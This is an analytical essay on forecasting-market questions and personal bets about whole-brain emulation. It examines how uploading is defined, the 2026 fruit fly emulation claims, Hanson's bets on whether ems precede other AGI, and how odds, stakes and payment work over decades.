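Most questions about brain emulation on forecasting platforms concern uploading, which is narrower than emulation because the result has to be a particular person. These questions use very different criteria for whether uploading has happened.

Manifold's *Human whole brain emulation before 2100?* requires that at least one person has used emulation successfully, meaning that more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that the person's identity and psychological continuity survived. Its creator admits that this definition is arbitrary. One commenter called the philosophers "quacks" who can't even agree that dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, is false.

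The commenter has found the criterion's weakness. It measures opinion about personal identity, which could shift with no change in the technology. A philosopher could accept that an emulation remembers everything and passes every test, and still hold that it is a copy of somebody who is now dead. If a quarter of philosophers think so, a flawless emulation would count as a failure. Philosophers could also mistake a very good imitation for an emulation, since they have no special way of telling the two apart. Nobody has said who would conduct the poll.

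Manifold's *Will a human brain (mind) be successfully uploaded into a computer* before 2075 requires a formal publication with at least ten signatories. Each needs a doctorate or equivalent in a relevant field, a research position and a record of peer-reviewed work. A position at a "reputable company" counts, and no rule excludes employees of the company making the claim. The signatures therefore mostly measure whether ten qualified people are willing to sign, and a well-funded start-up could find them among its own employees. Careful scientists might refuse to sign even after a real success, because the statement must say that the person's consciousness has moved to the computer.

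The same question calls for evidence such as recognition of memories "known only to that individual". Read literally, this means nobody else could confirm the memories. The person could solve this in the usual way, by writing down some memories before the scan, telling no one and leaving them with the arbiter in a sealed envelope.

Manifold's *Will a successful human brain uploading technology be developed* before 2040, by contrast, requires ten autobiographical memories that independent people who know the person can verify. This makes success easy to check but also easier to fake, because a friend who remembers a holiday may have posted photographs of it that a fake could draw on. The question therefore also requires a scan that captures at least 90% of the brain's neurons, synapses and glial cells (the brain's other main cells), along with "relevant molecular details". This would rule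 out a language model trained on the person's diaries, however well it described their memories.

This is the most thorough wording of the group, but a perfect emulation might fail it. The upload may deviate by no more than 5% from the person's earlier performance on a series of cognitive and behavioural tests, but people don't reproduce their own scores that exactly. Suppose a person who retakes a test has a 90% chance of landing within 5% of the first score. Over ten independent tests, the person or a perfect copy would have a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of staying within the limit every time. It would be fairer to test the person twice before the scan and allow the upload the same amount of variation.

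A Manifold question about animals has the best behavioural test. Researchers train an animal to behave differently from its peers, scan its brain, simulate the scan and see whether the simulation shows the learned behaviour. They must publish the result in a peer-reviewed journal or pass whatever check has replaced peer review by then. Any trainable animal counts, and the question's author confirmed that this includes a worm. The test measures whether a memory survived the scan, which is close to what people want to know about uploading.

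The researchers know which behaviour they are looking for, and could adjust the model until it appears. If the trained animal turns left and the others turn right, even an unadjusted model has a 50% chance of turning the correct way by luck. Scanning untrained animals as well would address both problems. A judge would receive pairs of simulations, one of a trained animal and one of an untrained animal, and pick the trained one without being told which is which. The chance of guessing five pairs correctly is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

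Other wordings are looser. Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* requires only that the emulation "appears to successfully behave like a human brain", and does not specify who must be convinced. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* requires a "viable (functioning, lasting, sane, etc.)" human emulated from the connectome. It sets no minimum duration for "lasting", and the "etc." lets whoever resolves the question add conditions.

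Under Manifold's *If human brain emulations are created, will the 10 highest GDP nations*, an emulation doesn't have to copy a particular person. It must pass a Turing test, in which questioners try to expose it as a machine, and its thinking must come from structures that resemble those of a human brain down to the level of neurons. It must also perform "any cognitive task" at least as well as the 10th percentile of humanity. Almost everyone is in the bottom tenth at some task, so a faithful emulation of an ordinary person would probably fail this last requirement.

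### The fruit fly in March 2026

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking through a sandpit towards slices of banana, stopping to groom itself and then eating. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickered beside it. On March 8 the company's chief executive claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the virtual fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026).

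The brain in the video was a 2024 model by the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues, built from a connectome of 139,255 neurons. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit: inputs raise its voltage, the voltage leaks away over time, and at a threshold the unit fires. All the units have the same threshold and the same delays. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

w_ij = g × A_ij

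where A_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, with a minus sign if j inhibits its targets, and g is one constant for the entire brain. Shiu's team chose g by trial and error. Considering how crude this is, the model does remarkably well. When Shiu activated the neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's proboscis.

Eon connected this brain to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

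1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them.
4. Controllers that have learned to imitate real flies turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

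Eon compares the chosen neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the problem, because most of what viewers recognised as a fly came from the equivalent of the engine. The model brain signals "forward" or "groom", and the body already has the movements built in. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, produce those movements, and the demonstration includes none of them.

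*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a three-line script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain and the video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation goes further and argues that such a body could make even a random generator's output look like fly behaviour.

Eon acknowledges most of this in its technical post. It says that the visual activity is "somewhat 'decorative'", with little influence on what the fly does, and that the team chose some links between brain and body by hand. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. The post does not mention the 91% figure or explain how anyone measured it, so a bettor should give that figure no weight.

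Andregg later defended the announcement by telling *The Verge* that there are "different levels" of upload. The essay counters that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would any brain model that uses anatomical data. That seems right, and bettors can't settle a wager with a term that covers all of those models.

### The September connectome and the games

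In September, Janelia, Google and their collaborators published a male fly connectome that includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacks. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* calls it the result of a decade-long partnership. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of *Doom* in which each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity works the controls, and damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells. In a similar *Super Mario 64* project, Mario jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

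The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault enjoyed these projects and looked for their source code. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he found that most of those he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had trained too heavily on one music track and couldn't play others, and it made little use of its visual input. Other projects placed a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome through training. In such cases the training can account for the skill, and a different network might have learned the game just as well.

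Mineault says bluntly that nobody has uploaded a fly, and his main reason applies to Eon's version too. To simulate a neuron mechanically, a modeller would need the strength and speed of its connections, which a wiring map leaves out. The modeller would also need the full shape of the neuron's branches and the concentrations of dozens of ion channels, the pores that let electrical charge in and out. Modellers fill these gaps with guesses, values from other studies or a fitting procedure, though Shiu's model has only one fitted constant.

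The missing details may matter less than this suggests. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from fly to fly and drives much of what the fly does. One commenter on the upload essay argued that artificial networks keep working after engineers prune them or round off their numbers, so brains, which evolved in noisier conditions, may tolerate a rough copy. Another replied that rounding produces mostly independent errors, while a missing signalling pathway pushes the whole system in one direction, much as a tiny dose of LSD does. The reply matters more to someone writing a contract, because a model with a missing pathway can behave perfectly until a situation requires that pathway, and a short demonstration may never include such a situation.

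### The fly under each definition

Most of the platform criteria are about humans, but replacing "person" with "fly" makes it easy to see how developments in 2026 would have been scored under them.

| Definition | Eon's fly | September game projects |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal brain emulation | close; disputed on cell types and neuron count | enough neurons in the map; the rest varies by project |
| Schons's faithful emulation | no | no |
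| Agreement of philosophers | almost certainly no | almost certainly no |
| Ten signatories with evidence | signatures possible, evidence missing | no |
| Learned behaviour after a scan | nobody tested it | nobody tested it |
| Scan, memories and 5% limit | no | no |
| "Appears to successfully behave" like the animal | arguably yes | no |

Eon's fly comes surprisingly close to a minimal emulation. It has a checked connectome, point neurons and spike timing. Whether it has cell types is doubtful, because its neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. On the preprint's scale, a model that only separates excitatory from inhibitory neurons is one step above a model with no cell types.

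It is also unclear whether the model has enough neurons, because sources report different counts. Of 139,255 neurons, 90% is about 125,330 and 95% is about 132,292. Eon's technical post gives the model approximately 140,000 neurons, which passes either threshold. Schons credits Shiu's model with "over 127,000", which would pass at 90% but might fail at 95%. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported "over 125,000" for Eon's fly, which could fall on either side of even the lower threshold. A bet with thousands of dollars on it could depend on which figure the arbiter uses.

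The male connectome raises a similar question about accuracy. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that only 40.1% of the connectome's 124.2 million connections have checked neurons at both ends. The map may still be good, since the unchecked fragments could be minor, but a bet on an "accurate connectome" needs a numerical threshold for accuracy.

The arbiter would also have to come from outside the field, which is small. Shiu worked on Eon's fly, owns part of the company and co-wrote the report that contains the minimum standard. The report discloses his stake, and nothing suggests it influenced the criteria, but someone who bet against Eon would probably not accept him as the arbiter.

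Eon's fly does best under definitions based only on structure or only on appearances, and badly under those that require comparing its inner workings with a living fly's. Carboncopies Foundation would ask whether the digital fly has the same internal compass, whether its state changes its behaviour in the same way, and whether it carries one individual's memories. In a related paper, *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) also use functional tests to decide how much detail a model needs. The game projects can't meet this standard because nobody knows how a real fly would play *Doom*.

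### Smaller brains first

A bet on a human emulation may outlive both bettors. Smaller brains offer events that people could settle much sooner, provided that each has a test to go with its neuron count. The following would be reasonable ones:

- Worm, about 300 neurons. Asterisk's standard is that a simulated worm should respond like a real one to a poke or a flash of light, and should not drift away from real behaviour over time. To make this measurable, the bettors could compare the paths of simulated and real worms for an hour after each poke. The average error should be no larger than the difference between two real worms under the same treatment.
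- Zebrafish larva, about 100,000 neurons. A public benchmark called ZAPBench already scores predictions of future activity in over 70,000 of its neurons, recorded during behavioural tasks. A model built from the larva's own connectome would have to beat the best purely statistical model, on a task that neither had seen. Without the connectome requirement, a good video predictor could win.
- Fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons in the brain and 166,700 with the nerve cord. The simulated nerve cord would have to move the legs itself, with no trained controllers. As a check, the testers would shuffle the connections and run the model again. If the fly still walks, the wiring wasn't responsible. The model should also reproduce the ring of neurons that serves as the fly's compass, with activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns.
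- Mouse, about 70 million neurons. Light reaches less than a millimetre into brain tissue with current methods, so nobody can check the activity of the whole brain against a recording. The trained-animal test avoids this, because it needs only a scan and a behaviour. Five pairs of trained and untrained mice, with a judge who doesn't know which is which, would be enough to rule out luck. The test is also more demanding here than in a fly, since learning shapes much more of a mammal's cortex.
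- Human, about 86 billion neurons. The test would combine a scan of the particular person with the sealed envelope of memories, and cognitive scores that differ no more than the person's own do on a second attempt.

The order is not strict, and either the fly or the zebrafish larva could come first. The fly has a finished connectome, but researchers have recorded only about 1% of its neurons at once, compared with roughly 80% in the zebrafish larva, whose connectome is still unfinished.

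The human test needs a speed limit, as the dishwashing robot did. The human-scale model on 14,000 processors ran 120 times slower than real time. At that speed, a one-hour interview about the memories in the envelope would take five days.

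## Betting on whether brain emulation or other AI comes first

Someone who can't say whether human brain emulation is 30 or 300 years away may still have a firm view on whether it will come before other kinds of AGI. Robin Hanson is roughly in that position. He has guessed that brain emulations, or "ems", will arrive within about a century, but he doesn't treat the guess as central. He expects ems to arrive before AGI built by other methods, even if they take many centuries.

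A bet on when something will happen needs a deadline. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a 2023 wager with Matthew Barnett on economic growth. Caplan pays Barnett if world output in any year exceeds 130% of its previous peak by January 1, 2043, and otherwise Barnett pays Caplan. Barring a death, one of them will owe the other money by then, even if output never grows that fast.

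A bet on order replaces the deadline with a trigger, an event that tells the parties when to check who is ahead. If the trigger never comes, nobody wins. Let e be the probability that ems are ahead when the trigger comes, and d the probability that other AI is. At even odds with a stake of S, the person who backs ems can expect to gain

eS − dS

which is positive whenever e is larger than d. Someone who gives ems 4%, other AI 2% and "never" 94% should therefore back ems, although the bet will almost certainly pay nothing. Accepting such a bet reveals very little about when a person expects either technology.

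### Hanson against Fox

Hanson's even-odds bet with Joshua Fox almost certainly dates from August 2013. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Fox uses the name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted in early 2013, and he expects Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, to be the first academic monograph on its subject.

The trigger is the first moment when non-biological general intelligence, at human level or above, controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do. Hanson and Fox measure this power in gate operations per second and count only control that is routine and fairly direct. They also count human brains, at their equivalent in gate operations.

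Nobody knows that number. Suppose that a brain is worth 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate from 2020. (Each takes many gate operations, but converting both sides at the same rate leaves the comparison unchanged.) An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about as many, so AI would need roughly 8.2 billion H100s to match the world's 8.2 billion people. One forecast put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. AI would then be short by a factor of about 205 at the end of 2026, and if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would close the gap in about six years:

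ln 205 / ln 2.5 ≈ 5.8

Suppose instead that we count a brain as the computing power needed to run a detailed emulation of it in real time, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The gap is then 14,000 times wider and takes ten more years to close. Both dates are probably too early, since humans also directly control many ordinary computers, and not every AI chip runs a general intelligence. But the choice between two defensible numbers moves the trigger by a decade, which could change the winner if ems are catching up at the time.

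One reader of Fox's post asked what happens if humans "control" the machines. Today a person can type one instruction and leave an AI agent to run programs for hours. The words "relatively-directly" seem to mean that the agent controls that computing power, though a losing bettor could argue that the person still does.

Once the trigger occurs, Hanson wins if emulation-based AGI controls more than half of the computing power controlled by non-biological entities, and Fox wins if other AGI controls more. The loser owes whatever $3,000 in a stock-index fund has grown to.

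Hanson could therefore win even if ems arrive second, and lose even if they arrive first. The bet also favours the less efficient technology, because it counts computing power instead of minds or useful work. By one 2026 estimate, one em would need about 20,000 H100s, while one running copy of a leading AI model needs 8 to 16. In a world with 1,000 ems and a million AI copies, the ems would use 20 million chips and the AIs at most 16 million, so Hanson would win even though few people there would say that ems dominated.

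The bet is void if its terms "make little sense" when the time comes. Hanson and Fox say, for example, that it may be too hard to tell whether a machine's intelligence is general or human-level, whether it is emulation-based, which devices contain computing power, or which devices control which others. They also promise to tolerate "modest levels of ambiguity". They chose no arbiter to decide whether an ambiguity is modest or voids the bet, and the winner and loser would have opposite interests in that decision. A reader of Hanson's blog remarked that the bet depends entirely on good faith, and that each man was in effect vouching for the other's honour.

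The first example on their list could easily come up. An AI may outdo specialists at some mental work but fail at things a teenager can do, and people could argue for years about whether it is human-level. The trigger requires a "first point in time", and people in such an argument would not agree on one.

The more basic problem Fox saw is that the bet may come due after human extinction, in an extreme utopia or dystopia, or after someone has copied the bettors' minds thousands of times. He suggested betting instead on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. A commenter passed on a version of this idea in which 20 younger people whose judgment the bettors respect would be asked in 2040 whether emulation or other AGI is more likely to come first. This bet would certainly resolve, but it would measure opinion, and the 20 people could all be wrong.

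A bet's deadline can also be counted from a trigger. In a separate discussion of what would follow the first ems, Hanson proposed a deadline of fewer than ten doublings of the economy after the point when renting an em costs about as much as a typical human's wages. A reader who expected slower growth wanted ten doublings or ten years, whichever was shorter.

### A language model under the 2013 terms

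Under the original terms, Hanson wins if the dominant AGI is "closely based on or derived from" emulations of human brains. In mid-August the two men added a way to judge this. They imagine a spectrum from an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain to general algorithms of the sort that typically appeared in AI journals at the time. The end closer to the actual outcome decides the bet.

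Neither man seems to have considered a large language model trained on human writing. If such a model became good enough to count as AGI, Fox would win. Its makers start with a network of random numbers and adjust them until the network predicts text well, without scanning a brain. The method they use had been in AI journals for decades. The usual network design, called a transformer, dates only from 2017, but the clarification covers algorithms "of the sort" found in the journals, which includes a neural network that learns from data.

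Hanson's reasoning has held up better than his side of the bet. He expected new minds to have an advantage if they could inherit the detail of human minds "wholesale", and a language model inherits a good deal of it. It learns vocabulary, manners, legal reasoning and jokes from what people wrote, without anyone copying a brain. The spectrum treats copying a brain and inventing a general algorithm as opposites, so it has no clear place for a language model, which uses a general algorithm to copy what brains produce. Anyone drafting the bet today should state where learning from human output belongs.

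A compressed em is harder to classify. Engineers might train an ordinary neural network to imitate a running em, then switch the em off and keep the network, which needs far fewer chips. Hanson would win under the original wording, because the network derives from an emulation. But the network has none of the brain's cell connections and runs on a general algorithm, which puts it nearer Fox's end of the spectrum. Since the clarification is meant to interpret the original wording, Fox probably has the better claim, though Hanson could fairly ask for the bet to be voided.

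Readers of Hanson's blog asked him about similar cases when he offered to bet more widely. One was willing to risk $1,000 against $10 that other AI would come first, an implied probability of 99%, provided that they could agree on what an em is. This reader described the emulated brain of a firefighter, altered to feel no pain or fear, to need no sleep and to care only about fires, and asked whether it was still an em. The answer in the thread was that anything that starts as a working simulation of a particular brain remains an em, even after substantial changes. Another reader offered more generous terms and would have paid Hanson if brain wiring from a scan contributed at all.

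A third reader wanted a rigorous definition and a named judge, and found Hanson "pretty cavalier" for someone who thinks betting makes people clarify things. Hanson thought the difference between an em and a merely brain-inspired design would be clear enough without much work on a definition. He may be right about a firefighter em, but the compressed em suggests he was too relaxed about the definition.

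### Hanson against Barnett

Hanson and Barnett will settle their bet when US labour participation falls below 10%. Hanson wins if "em-like" automation then contributes more to gross domestic product (GDP) than "AGI-like" automation, and Barnett wins if it contributes less. Barnett tagged his Metaculus question about the bet with "S&P 500 Index", which suggests that its stakes also grow with the stock market.

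The trigger is much easier to check than Fox's, because the US government publishes the participation rate every month, but it may come very late. The rate has been a little above 60% in recent years. It counts people looking for work as well as people who have it, so someone who loses a job to a machine still counts until they stop looking. A law reserving some jobs for humans could keep the rate above 10% indefinitely, and the bet would then never resolve, however good the machines became.

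Other bettors have used the same statistic with a date. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, quotes a 2026 offer whose maker can win only if, among many other conditions, at least 68% of Americans aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force on February 14, 2029. The age limit excludes most students and retired people, so the figure reflects automation more and ageing less. But the offer tests whether AI upends the economy within three years, and cannot show which kind of AI did it.

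Counting output also removes the odd advantage that Fox's terms give to inefficient minds, because an em that uses 20,000 chips to write a memo is credited with only one memo. But national accounts break down output by product and industry, not by the kind of mind that produced it. Suppose ems manage teams of AIs, and GDP would fall by 60% without the ems and by 70% without the AIs. The two contributions add up to 130% of GDP, so the parties would need a rule for dividing the overlap.

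Brian Wang objected that "AGI-like" is undefined, and the missing definition could decide the bet. Participation might fall below 10% because of thousands of narrow systems, each good at one job. If these count as AGI-like, Barnett wins easily. If they don't, most of the automation falls outside both categories, and a small em industry could beat an even smaller AGI industry. "Em-like" is also vague, but it at least implies descent from a brain scan. Barnett and Hanson could fix the problem with "AGI-like" by counting in Barnett's favor all automation that doesn't descend from a brain scan.

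### Copying the mind or building another

Hanson's case for ems starts from the difficulty of building complicated systems from scratch. Bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have all accumulated detail that fits their surroundings. Hanson argues that the more of this detail a system has, the more sense it makes to adapt it rather than start again. He considers the human mind one of the most intricate of these systems, and the world economy has adapted to human minds in turn. A company that could copy a mind would get all this detail at once, while its rivals would have to reinvent it.

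He estimated that, at past rates of progress, AI built by the usual methods would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield.

Some critics accepted that ems would come first but expected other AI to follow within hours. This objection matters a great deal for a bet on which is ahead at a trigger. Hanson replied that the world economy doubles roughly every 15 years, so three centuries of progress is 20 doublings. If ems arrive halfway, ten doublings remain. An em economy that doubled every month might finish them in ten months, but it would be 1,024 times larger by then. If he is right about the starting point, that is probably enough growth for ems to overtake humans before other AI catches up.

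The usual reply is that engineers can reach human-level AI without copying the brain's detail. Hanson's readers pointed out that planes are not simulated birds, pumps are not scanned hearts and cameras are not scanned eyes. The response was that describing what a bird needs to fly takes a handful of bits, while describing how to make a mind smart takes vastly more. One critic asked what theorem this claim followed from.

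No theorem supports it, and there is a decent argument on the other side. Another reader noted that the instructions for growing a brain fit into the human genome, which he put at 200 megabytes, while slicing and imaging a brain would produce zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a million billion megabytes). The genome is actually a few times larger than he said, but still far smaller than the imaging data. If the inherited design is that small, most of the detail in an adult mind must come from growth and experience. Language models are good evidence that a machine can learn much of that detail from text.

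Some of the detail may not be worth having, either. One reader observed that cash machines, unlike bank clerks, don't maintain social relationships. In 2017 a commenter on Econlib, a US economics site, predicted that truly human-like programs would stay extremely rare because employers would prefer software that is never distracted, sleepy, jealous or greedy. The commenter probably underrated how much human skill depends on human motives, but employers do seem content with software that lacks those motives.

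Hanson tested his doubts about ordinary AI with a shorter-term bet that OpenAI's GPT line of language models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. He lost, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line of language models* (2020).

A 2026 analysis of the costs of whole-brain emulations (ems) concludes that they will probably arrive after AGI and will not be competitive with purpose-built AI even then. One em would need 20,000 chips, which cost $40,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. The em might run at up to five times human speed, so an hour's worth of human work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A leading AI model can draft a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. An em would need several hours, making its memo about a million times more expensive.

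Cheaper chips would not make ems more competitive, because they would make other AI cheaper too, but compressing ems might. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, one H100 performs about as many operations per second as a brain's useful work requires, and an em compressed to run on one would cost $2 an hour. Nobody knows whether engineers could do this while preserving the person's long-term memory and character. According to the analysis, compressed ems would probably still lose, because they would inherit the brain's inefficiencies, including all the work it does on things other than abstract thought. Even if they won, they might not help Hanson, because Fox could argue that a sufficiently compressed em counts in his favor.

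The timing estimate also weakens Hanson's argument. Even if a superintelligent AI did the research, people or robots would still have to slice, expand, stain and image a brain, after testing the process on mice. The analysis estimates that this would take about six months if everything goes right the first time, and more realistically over a year. The other AI would have that year to spread. Hanson's argument about inherited detail works only if the emulation is available before its rivals have learned most of what was worth copying, which now looks unlikely.

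### What forecasters give Hanson

Forecasters on Metaculus also think brain emulation is unlikely to come first. In October 2025, 434 of them gave a 1% chance of a yes on the question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence* (2016). A group of 88 also gave a 1% chance to mind uploading before AGI. The median forecast for the first full emulation of a human brain was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207.

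In 2024, forecasters gave Hanson a slightly higher chance, 3%, of winning his bet against Barnett. The terms may explain some of the difference, since Hanson can win even if ems don't come first, as long as they contribute more than other AI once hardly anyone works. But a difference of a point or two between such low estimates could come from who happened to answer.

If the same 3% applied to the bet with Fox, Hanson's expected result on the original $3,000 stake would be

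0.03 × $3,000 − 0.97 × $3,000 = −$2,820

He agreed to even odds in 2013, before any language model could hold a useful conversation, while the forecasters had another decade of evidence. Comparing his odds with theirs shows how far opinion has moved against ems coming first, but it isn't a fair way to grade his judgment at the time.

### The wager Caplan declined

In July 2017 Hanson proposed a wager related to ems, but about people's attitudes rather than timing. In a survey ten years earlier, people had rated a robot low on its capacity for experience. Hanson thought this was because the robot seemed to lack pain, pleasure, rage, desire and personality, which ems would display in abundance. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that if researchers extended the survey to characters like the robots in *Westworld*, people would see them as creatures we should avoid hurting.

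Caplan, who had criticised Hanson's work on ems, took the offer as aimed at him and declined it on Econlib for three reasons. He gave little weight to any single academic paper, especially on a topic so odd that only unusual researchers would study it. He also saw little connection between the survey and how humans would treat ems. And he thought people might call ems human in a survey and then act otherwise, just as most people who praise vegetarianism still eat meat.

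One reader replied that Caplan's first reason was a reason to accept the bet, because a careful new survey would expose a biased old one. But Caplan distrusted the whole field, not just the old paper, and the same kind of researcher would run the new survey. His third reason is the strongest, because people can answer a survey without having to act on their answer, and Hanson's larger claim was about behaviour. Another commenter expected the opposite gap between answers and behaviour, with people dismissing ems as mere programs until they had spent time with one.

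Caplan offered bets on laws instead. He would bet that no country with more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States will not extend the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Both events would be easy to verify, though "any AI" covers far more than ems. Caplan was happy in principle to bet over a century but saw no convenient way to do it. He suggested that Hanson pay him immediately, and that he would pay Hanson, at better odds, if either event happened while both were alive. Hanson could therefore lose his money even if he was right about ems, since they might not arrive until, say, 2090, after one or both men had died.

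## Setting odds, stakes and payment over decades

Caplan asked for Hanson's money up front because he saw no convenient way to run a bet for a century. An eight-year bet has a smaller version of the same problem. A dollar now, a dollar in 2030 and a dollar the loser may never pay have different values, but the formula for implied probability counts them as equal. A bettor's odds can therefore be a poor guide to what the bettor believes.

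### Eight years with $1,500

In the 2030 version of the 2022 offer, Helm-Burger staked $1,500 that AI would advance quickly, against $500 from Barnett and Besiroglu. Going by the stakes alone, he needed a 75% chance of winning to break even. One reader objected that anyone on his side would lock up money for eight years for "a measly 33% return", less than an index fund would probably earn.

Suppose Helm-Burger had given his $1,500 to a third party who paid no interest. If he won, he would collect $2,000 after about eight years:

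(2,000 / 1,500)^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 3.7% a year

An index fund growing at 7% a year would have turned the same $1,500 into about $2,577 by 2030, so the bettor would do better not to bet, even if he were certain to win the $2,000. A savings account at 3% would have given him $1,900, and he would need a 95% chance of winning the bet to do as well.

Neither side had to lock up money for this bet. The reader who accepted it described payment only after the result, so he could leave his $1,500 in an index fund until then. Any gain or loss would come on the same date, so interest doesn't change the break-even chance, which stays at 75%. The wait only makes the bet worth less today. Someone 90% sure of winning would expect to gain 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $1,500 = $300 in 2030, which is worth about $175 in 2022 at 7% a year. The objection about locking up money therefore applies when a third party holds the stakes,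 but mostly not to informal bets like this one.

### Whether the money arrives, and what it will buy

Interest is the easy part. Helm-Burger gets paid only if AI advances quickly, and in that world he may have less use for money. Let v be the value to him of a dollar in the world where he wins, compared with a dollar in the world where he loses, and let q be the chance that the losers pay. With a as his own stake and b as theirs, he breaks even at

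p = a / (a + qvb)

If someone betting on rapid progress is sure of payment but would value a dollar half as much after it happens, his break-even chance rises from 75% to 86%. If he would value a dollar a tenth as much, it rises to 97%. Someone who gave rapid progress an 80% chance could sensibly refuse a bet that seems to require only 75%.

Readers disagreed about what the refusals meant. One was surprised that so few of the site's many believers in imminent AGI had taken the bet, and wondered whether they really believed it. Another had already warned that the odds would have to change a lot before refusals could count as evidence. The warning is sound, though it applies less to this bet than to most. The bet's conditions included test scores, a dishwashing robot and a self-driving car. Money would still buy things in a world where all of these conditions were met, but it may be worth much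 less in one where ems or other AI have replaced most workers.

The reader who accepted the bet cared little about the payment terms. He wanted to convince people that he took his beliefs seriously, and the sum was too small to change how he lived. The stakes are only a rough guide to what such a bettor believes, because he might accept an expected loss for the publicity.

Conditions that cancel a bet can mislead in the other direction. Another reader was willing to bet on fast progress by 2030, but only if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI labs would void the bet. Suppose this reader gave fast progress a 60% chance, slow progress for technical reasons 25%, and a deliberate slowdown 15%. If the bet stands, the reader's chance of winning is 60 / 85, or about 71%. The reader could therefore accept odds that imply 70% while giving fast progress only 60%. The condition would also be hard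 to apply. Someone immediately asked whether OpenAI had already triggered it by testing GPT-4 for months before release.

Death is a more ordinary reason for non-payment. A commenter on Fox's post noted that a personal bet on human extinction before 2040 is really a bet on extinction or one's own death before then. Caplan and Barnett call off their bet on world economic growth if either of them dies. This favors Barnett, who wins as soon as one year's growth is high enough, while Caplan has to wait until 2043 with both men alive. If the chance that both survive is 81% until 2043 and 90% until Barnett would typically win, Caplan needs about an 82% chance of being right to break even, rather than 80%.

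That effect is small over 20 years. But the median Metaculus forecast puts the first full human brain emulation 47 years away, when most adults who bet on it today will be dead or very old. Such a bet needs a clause about heirs and should state whether an emulation of a dead bettor can collect.

### Stakes that follow the stock market

The terms that Hanson published link the $3,000 stakes in his bet with Fox to funds like the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Fox announced the bet on August 13, 2013, according to a list of posts on the LessWrong page *[LINK] Cochrane on Existential Risk*. The index was then at about 1,694. It closed at 7,401.26 on December 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), so the stake is now worth roughly

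$3,000 × 7,401 / 1,694 ≈ $13,100

That leaves out dividends. Reinvesting them at roughly 2% a year would bring the total to about $17,000. The terms don't mention dividends, though the word "invested" suggests they count.

Neither man gives up any investment return under this arrangement, because either can keep $3,000 in a fund until the bet is decided. But a loser who had spent that money might be unable or unwilling to pay, since at 7% a year a debt of $13,100 would grow to about $131,000 by the end of 2060.

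Caplan and Barnett used the S&P 500 for a different reason. Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet* that $2,000 will be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett is right about explosive growth. Linking the stakes to shares should help, but it makes the odds harder to interpret. Caplan would pay the value of $2,000 in shares and Barnett the value of $500, which implies a break-even probability of 20% for Barnett. If explosive growth made share prices three times as high as they would otherwise be, Barnett would stand to win the equivalent of $6,000 against a loss of $500, and his break-even probability would be 500 / 6,500, or 7.7%. It would return to 20% if each dollar were worth only a third as much to him in that richer world. By accepting, he showed that he puts the chance of explosive growth above some threshold from 7.7% to 20%, but only he knows where in that range it falls.

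Even a bet tied to a well-specified index can contain small errors. Barnett's earlier growth bet with Ted Sanders, at $4,000 against $1,000, depends on a particular index fund's closing price on July 1, 2023, a Saturday, when the fund had no closing price. Friday's price is the obvious substitute, and a dispute over it is unlikely.

A larger weakness is that a share index may not reflect the upheaval the bettors care about. If private companies or governments own the first ems, the S&P 500 might rise very little while the economy changes completely. Fox warned that in an extreme future the payment currency may be "missing or altered beyond recognition", and an index fund would not protect against that.

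### Payment in advance

Someone who expects AI to end the world has no use for winnings afterwards, so the doubter can pay first. In January 2017 Caplan (2017) sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI may kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Each man can benefit if his view is right, because Yudkowsky has the money while he can still use it and Caplan gets twice as much back if the world survives.

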